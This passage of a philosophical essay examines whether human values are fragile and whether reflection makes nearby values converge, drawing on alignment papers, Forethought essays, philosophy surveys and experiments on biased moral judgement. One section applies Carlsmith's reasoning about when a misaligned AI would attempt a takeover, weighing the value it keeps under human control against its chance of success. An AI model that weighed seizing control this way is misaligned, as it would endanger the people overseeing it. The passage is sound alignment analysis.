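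*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes beyond showing that some objectives lead to catastrophe. It treats the designer's preferences, the environment and the proxy as uncertain, and gives conditions under which virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. An objective that avoided this would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount also avoids catastrophe, and produces valuable outcomes. The result depends on the paper's conditions, which describe complex environments where simple or random behaviour does little harm.

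Their definition of catastrophe also differs from Yudkowsky's. They compare an agent that knows nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, with a brilliant agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. In the cases they have in mind, the brilliant agent's result is worth close to zero to the designer and the untrained robot's is worth much more. They place a safety threshold somewhere between the two and call anything below it catastrophic. If the threshold is near the top of that range, a future slightly worse than the one the untrained robot leaves counts as a catastrophe, though it may be far from worthless.

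### The railway from the agent's side

All of these models judge the outcome by the original values, which are the human function *f* in Cross and colleagues' proofs and the designer's own preferences in Marklund and colleagues'. The agent's function determines the outcome but plays no part in judging it. The models assume this standard, and no theorem supports it.

Cross and colleagues don't reverse the roles, but we can do so with the numbers in their railway table. By human values, the agent's favourite setting is the crash, which scores 0 when humans could have had 0.9. By the agent's values, the humans' favourite setting scores 0.9 when the agent could have had 1.0. Humans lose everything if the agent decides, but the agent keeps 90% if the humans decide. (If we count from the worst setting by the agent's values, which scores 0.4, the agent keeps 83%.)

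The human and agent functions disagree about one setting in four, so the distance between them is the same from either side, yet fragility isn't symmetric. This is consistent with the finite theorem. The agent considers one setting perfect, so a function would have to disagree with it about at least two settings to be catastrophic for the agent, and the human function disagrees about only one. This asymmetry comes from which setting they disagree about, because the agent misjudges the setting humans like least and agrees with them about the one they like most. The earlier asymmetry, between people who want bliss and people who only want to prevent suffering, came from what each group cared about.

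The function with the spike can produce either pattern. Suppose the tolerance *α* is 0.02. The construction then lowers the top of the human function by 0.01, so the agent scores the best human world at 0.99 if the dip is elsewhere. But if humans have a single best world, we could put the dip there, and each side's best world would be the other's worst. Both agents pass the same test, so we can't work out how an AI would rate a human future from how humans would rate the AI's, even if we know exactly how far apart their values are.

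This affects whether humans and the AI would come into conflict. By Carlsmith's reasoning, an AI that would keep 90% of what it values under human control, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed, would try only if its chance of success were above 90%. An AI might therefore have little reason to fight humans, even if they would lose everything in a takeover.

### If reflected values were the standard

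None of these models includes reflection. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can replace the proxy as the world changes, which improves the results, but what they want never changes. To judge by reflected values, we need a third function *h*, which scores worlds as people would after reflecting. Even then, researchers could test an agent's function *g* only against *f*, the values people have now, because nobody knows *h*.

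This change hardly affects one part of the argument, the claim that some function passes the test and leads to disaster. Suppose people would score some possible world, perhaps one full of torture, close to zero however they reflected. If we put the spike there, the agent's function still passes the test against *f*, and optimizing it leads to a world that is bad by reflected values too. This works even if *h* is very different from *f*, and even if different people would end up with different versions of *h*.

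The standard matters much more for a particular error. Suppose a copying error removes the love of novelty and an optimizer brings about Future B. The retained share is 1% by the original values, but might be 5% or 100% by reflected values. Knowing *f* and *g* exactly wouldn't tell us which, because neither determines *h*.

Optimizing the original values, *f*, is safe by definition if *f* is the standard, but it could be catastrophic if *h* is the standard, because *f* may then be slightly wrong. The world that scores highest on people's present values might be a strange one that they would find dreadful after thinking about it, much as the railway agent prefers the crash. A machine that optimized those values perfectly would then cause a catastrophe by the standard of their reflected values.

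Grace suggests that reflection could also work in an AI's favour. Even one person might reach different values depending on fairly arbitrary details of how they reflected, so a slightly misaligned AI could have the same values as some reflected version of that person. By that version's standard, the AI's future would have a retained share of 100%. How much value the other versions would think was lost depends on how much their values differ from that version's, and where.

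## Whether nearby values converge on reflection

Reflection might lead one person to several different sets of values, but it might also lead different people to the same set. If you and someone whose values differ slightly from yours would agree completely after enough learning and reasoning, you would share the same reflected values, and neither of you could dismiss a judgement of a future based on them as the other's opinion. If reflection never removed such differences, each starting point would lead to its own reflected standard, and the best future by one standard might be worthless by another.

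The same question arises when a copying error changes a mind's values. If people with the original values and minds with the changed ones would reach the same values on reflection, then anyone who accepts reflection as the standard can use those shared values to settle the two sides' disagreement about Future B, the endlessly repeated moment. Someone who judges by the original values as they stand has less reason to care about this convergence, because both sides might come to agree that novelty never mattered.

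### Two claims that can come apart

Carlsmith distinguishes his fragility claim from another he calls "extremely non-convergent reflection". The fragility claim is about agents whose *reflected* values differ slightly. The non-convergence claim is that if agents' preferences or ethical convictions differ slightly before reflection, their reflected values will also differ at least somewhat. Either claim could be true without the other.

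The table gives the share of value you should expect to be retained, judged by your own reflected values, if an agent with values close to yours takes control of the future and optimizes it intensely.

| Is value fragile? | Does reflection converge? | Neighbour reflects first | Neighbour doesn't reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | near 0% | near 0% |
| yes | yes | 100% | near 0% |
| no | no | high, if your reflected values stay close | high, if reflection would change you little |
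| no | yes | 100% | high, if reflection would change you little |

Carlsmith calls the combination in the top row "real-world divergence". It again implies that nobody else is fit to shape the future, however carefully they have thought about it.

If value is fragile but reflection converges, a neighbour who reflects is no threat. A small difference between your reflected values would still be disastrous, but convergence leaves no difference. If value isn't fragile and reflection doesn't converge, you and the neighbour go on disagreeing, but the result is tolerable. One example is the optimizer that gave joy slightly too much weight and still kept 96% of the attainable worth.

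The third row needs a qualification, because the non-convergence claim doesn't limit how far apart two people's values end up. If reflection turns slight differences into large ones, a future shaped by your neighbour's reflected values could be worthless to you, even though slight differences in reflected values do little harm.

Carlsmith's best guess is that reflection doesn't diverge extremely, at least on the most familiar ideas of what it involves. He expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various people would consider best on reflection were pretty great by his own values. He offers these views as impressions, without a long defense. Slightly different versions of one person are much more alike than two people usually are, so he could be right about them even if two sisters would still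 disagree however long they reflected.

### The neighbour who doesn't reflect

Convergence protects you only if an optimizer with nearby values reflects and then acts on the result. It might be able to reach your values after a thousand years of thought, but if it starts rebuilding the galaxies today, it will use the values it has today. Convergence therefore makes no difference in the right-hand column of the table.

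Carlsmith sees some reason to expect capable agents to reflect. If an agent's reflected values are what it should pursue by its own standards, ignoring them is a mistake, and sophisticated agents tend to avoid mistakes. He adds that this leaves open how thorough the reflection would be and how long it would take.

How much reflection is needed depends on how fragile value is. Suppose your values and another agent's start 0.1 apart on some scale, and each round of reflection halves the gap. If any gap below 0.03 is harmless, two rounds are enough. If only gaps below 0.001 are harmless, it takes seven rounds, and an agent that stops after five could still ruin the future for you.

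People may not want to follow their reflected values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests ahead of anyone else's. Most people would buy the present anyway. Forethought also points out that politicians choose advisers who already share their worldview, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same.

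An adviser with excellent arguments might still fail to persuade you, because an argument that would move you after a million years of thought might not move you now. The essay compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Some moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could lead them to agree. Better reasoning could also remove mistakes that people would recognize once pointed out. Forethought expects advanced AI to help a great deal with both, since each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, each lasting millions of years. But if people also differ in what they value for its own sake, or in how they think they should reflect, removing these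 errors won't necessarily make them agree.

People also seem to agree about a lot already, since nearly everyone thinks that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought replies that these things are useful for almost any goal, so people with quite different final values will want them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better hospitals. But once everyone is healthy and technology can produce very specific kinds of life, the first person may want undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second person won't want.

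Some of the agreement may come from social pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that ended plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A person reflecting alone, with nothing to gain from conforming, might have kept the older view.

The essay also suggests that people still have similar values because they have hardly begun to reflect. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in directions one degree apart are only 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes open ground, though. If they were both walking down into the same valley, they would get closer together, and people disagree about whether moral reflection brings values together in this way.

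The history of moral change could be evidence of convergence. Over the past few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and in favour of democracy and equal rights for women. Forethought thinks this is weak evidence, because modern values shaped the people who now judge the change to be progress. The trend might also have depended on who won particular wars or on the needs of industrial economies, neither of which would keep pushing values in the same direction in a very different world. People also won some of these improvements by campaigning for themselves, which chickens can't do, and neither could artificial minds designed never to complain.

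People might also come to agree by deferring to one another. Someone who knows that equally careful thinkers have different intuitions might give their own intuition very little weight and follow the average view. People could then act alike while still feeling differently. Deferring makes sense if everyone's intuitions are evidence about one moral truth, but someone who thinks their values are simply what they care about has no such reason to defer. The average also depends on whose views are counted, so including many paperclip maximizers would change it.

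If there is a moral truth, people who start with very different values could converge on it. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely in that case, but thinks the truth might strike most people as strange or even alien, so they could come to believe it without wanting to act on it. Philosophers called internalists hold that sincerely believing an act to be wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are wrong, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before. Even if they are right, people who suspect that morality would demand a lot of them may prefer not to find out.

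### How small differences could grow

In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant imagines people reaching their final values by repeatedly modifying their own minds. One person might begin by strengthening their safeguards against simplifying their values, and another by weakening theirs. Their first steps would affect every later one, so the two could end up with very different values. The other participant replies that this could also happen through ordinary thinking if people start with different intuitions, and that differences in intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions would matter most.

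The second participant gets bored, but he sees no clear reason to turn that feeling into a preference about the future. His best explanation for why a future of easy, repeated pleasure puts him off is that he wants to show other people he likes a challenge, and he doesn't want to base his values on that. He also thinks people need a reason to turn an intuition into a preference, rather than a reason to discard it. Someone else with the same feelings could follow the opposite rule and keep every value until they found something wrong with it. If neither found a decisive argument, he would stop valuing novelty while the other person continued to value it.

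A simple model shows how convergence and divergence can both occur. Let *w* be how much a person cares about novelty, from 0 to 1, and suppose each round of reflection replaces it with

$$w' = 3w^2 - 2w^3.$$

People who start above 0.5 move towards 1 and those who start below it move towards 0, while anyone at exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 stays there. People who start at 0.7 and 0.8 therefore end up agreeing, but people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite extremes. If starting points are evenly spread and neighbours differ by 0.02, only about 2% of neighbouring pairs fall on opposite sides of 0.5. So reflection can have more than one stable end point and still bring most near neighbours together, which fits Carlsmith's guess.

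In this model, reflection repairs a copying error that lowers *w* from 0.8 to 0.7. If the error instead lowers *w* to 0.1, *w* crosses the boundary, and reflection removes the remaining concern for novelty. Yudkowsky's examples, in which a whole component of value is missing, look more like the larger error. Reflection could restore the missing component only if the mind had some other reason to want it.

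Other rules would give much less convergence. Some people on LessWrong worry that reflection might be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow wherever a person starts. If gaps doubled in every round, a difference of 0.001 would grow to more than half the scale after nine rounds, and almost all neighbours would separate. Nobody knows which rule, if any, resembles how people reflect.

### How exact the agreement has to be

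Forethought concludes that even under reasonably good conditions, people are unlikely to converge widely on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. Its main argument for the case where there is no moral truth independent of us is that ethics has too many "free parameters", or settings that reflection would have to fix. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians must still agree on which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, before they can agree about the best future. Shared human preferences seem far too weak to lead them to the same answer. People who don't become utilitarians have even more to settle, such as how to trade one good against another. Each person's way of reflecting adds further settings.

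The essay compares three possibilities: almost nobody with different preferences would converge, humans would generally converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or a good share of humans, aliens and AIs would all converge. Many people hold the second view, but the essay argues that it is less plausible than the other two. If something in the world makes minds converge, such as the strength of the correct arguments, it should affect aliens too. Without such an influence, being human isn't enough to make people converge.

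That makes it harder to apply the fragility argument to machines but not to humans. However, the case against the middle view relies on the premise that a mostly-great future is a very narrow target. If value is less fragile than that, two people's reflected values might differ in a hundred details and each person might still rate the other's future at 90%. Fragility and convergence are separate claims, but the more fragile value is, the more closely people's reflected values must match for them to rate each other's futures highly.

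The argument about free parameters also applies better to some pairs of nearby values than to others. Two strangers would have to settle many parameters in the same way to converge. Two copies of you that differ only in what they had for breakfast already share almost all of them, and may settle the rest in the same way unless reflection magnifies the difference. An AI with slightly wrong values could resemble either case, depending on whether it also thinks about values much as we do.

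People whose values never converge could still divide up the universe or trade. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted the greatest possible total happiness, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People with similar values may find it harder to reach such bargains. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but pray to different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want to use the same things in incompatible ways. If Annie and Bob each control half of the resources, value them linearly and can't find a use that suits them both, each gets about half the value they would get from controlling everything. Threats could make the result much worse, since Annie might threaten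 to create something Bob hates unless he gives up part of his share.

MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to closer to 10% because of some of these arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis.

### What philosophers' disagreements show

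Professional philosophers have spent more time than most people thinking about what is valuable, so their views are some evidence of where careful thought leads. In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed a survey out of 7,685 invited, mostly in English-speaking countries. Respondents could endorse more than one answer to some questions.

| Question | Views that respondents accepted or leaned towards |
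|---|---|
| Moral theory | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What makes a life go well | objective list 53%, desire satisfaction 19%, hedonism 13% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | no 77%, yes 13% |
| Is there a moral truth independent of us? (moral realism) | yes 62%, no 26% |
| Does moral judgement always motivate? | yes 41%, no 39% |

An objective list theory counts several things, such as knowledge and friendship, as good for people whether or not they want them. Philosophers agreed more about some practical questions. About 82% considered abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible.

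The table shows that years of training don't produce agreement on the questions that matter most for fragility. The 13% who would enter the experience machine have presumably heard the arguments against it. But the survey records only philosophers' current views, so it can't show whether thinking brought them closer together. The labels are also a poor measure of how much philosophers disagree, since two hedonists may disagree about the best future and a deontologist and a virtue ethicist might be happy with the same one.

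Some of these philosophers had also answered a similar survey in 2009. Over eleven years, support for most positions within this group shifted by less than two percentage points. The largest shift was about six points, towards refusing to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. These are net changes, so individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. If individuals changed as little as the totals did, these philosophers had mostly stopped changing their views while still disagreeing. Idealized reflection might still change their views, because it would give them far more time and information, and minds better suited to reflection.

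Experiments can test whether irrelevant details affect the judgements people would start from. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one case, someone flips a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone pushes a man into its path or drops a person there through a trapdoor. The researchers varied the order of the cases. They also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

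The order of the cases made a large difference: 24% of participants gave switching and pushing the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when pushing came first. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else. It wasn't detectably smaller among participants who were told to reflect, who specialized in ethics, or who claimed to have held a stable opinion beforehand. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases alike when the switch came first, and 56% when it came second.

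Wording also affected participants' choices between a safe programme and a risky one for dealing with a disaster. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the risky programme when the outcomes were described as numbers of people saved, and 79% did when the same outcomes were described as numbers of deaths.

If two otherwise identical people can reach different verdicts because they met two cases in a different order, where reflection leads may depend on the path it takes, as sceptics about convergence fear. But participants in this experiment's reflective group typically spent only about 98 seconds on the first boxcar case and 66 on the second. Someone with a thousand years could learn about order effects, consider the cases in every order and look for a judgement that held in all of them. The order of the cases also had no detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed a general principle about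 harming one person as a means of saving others, although Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found such an effect in an earlier study. If long reflection relies more on principles than on reactions to single cases, it may be less sensitive to order than these ratings suggest.

Personality could be harder to correct for than the order of the questions. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, used a validated test to measure people's knowledge of the free will debate. Extraversion, which is partly heritable, influenced judgements about freedom and responsibility even among people with expert knowledge. Two people could therefore know the same arguments and tend towards different judgements because of temperament, which counts against the idea that shared facts alone produce agreement. The study doesn't show whether an extravert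 who learned of the influence would want to correct for it, or whether an introvert would accept the correction.

A closer test of convergence would start with people with nearly the same values, have them reflect separately for a long time, and measure whether their values had become more similar. The separation matters because people who deliberate together may agree in order to get along. Even then, the experiment would cover only months or years of human thought, and a pair whose values were still converging when it ended might diverge later.
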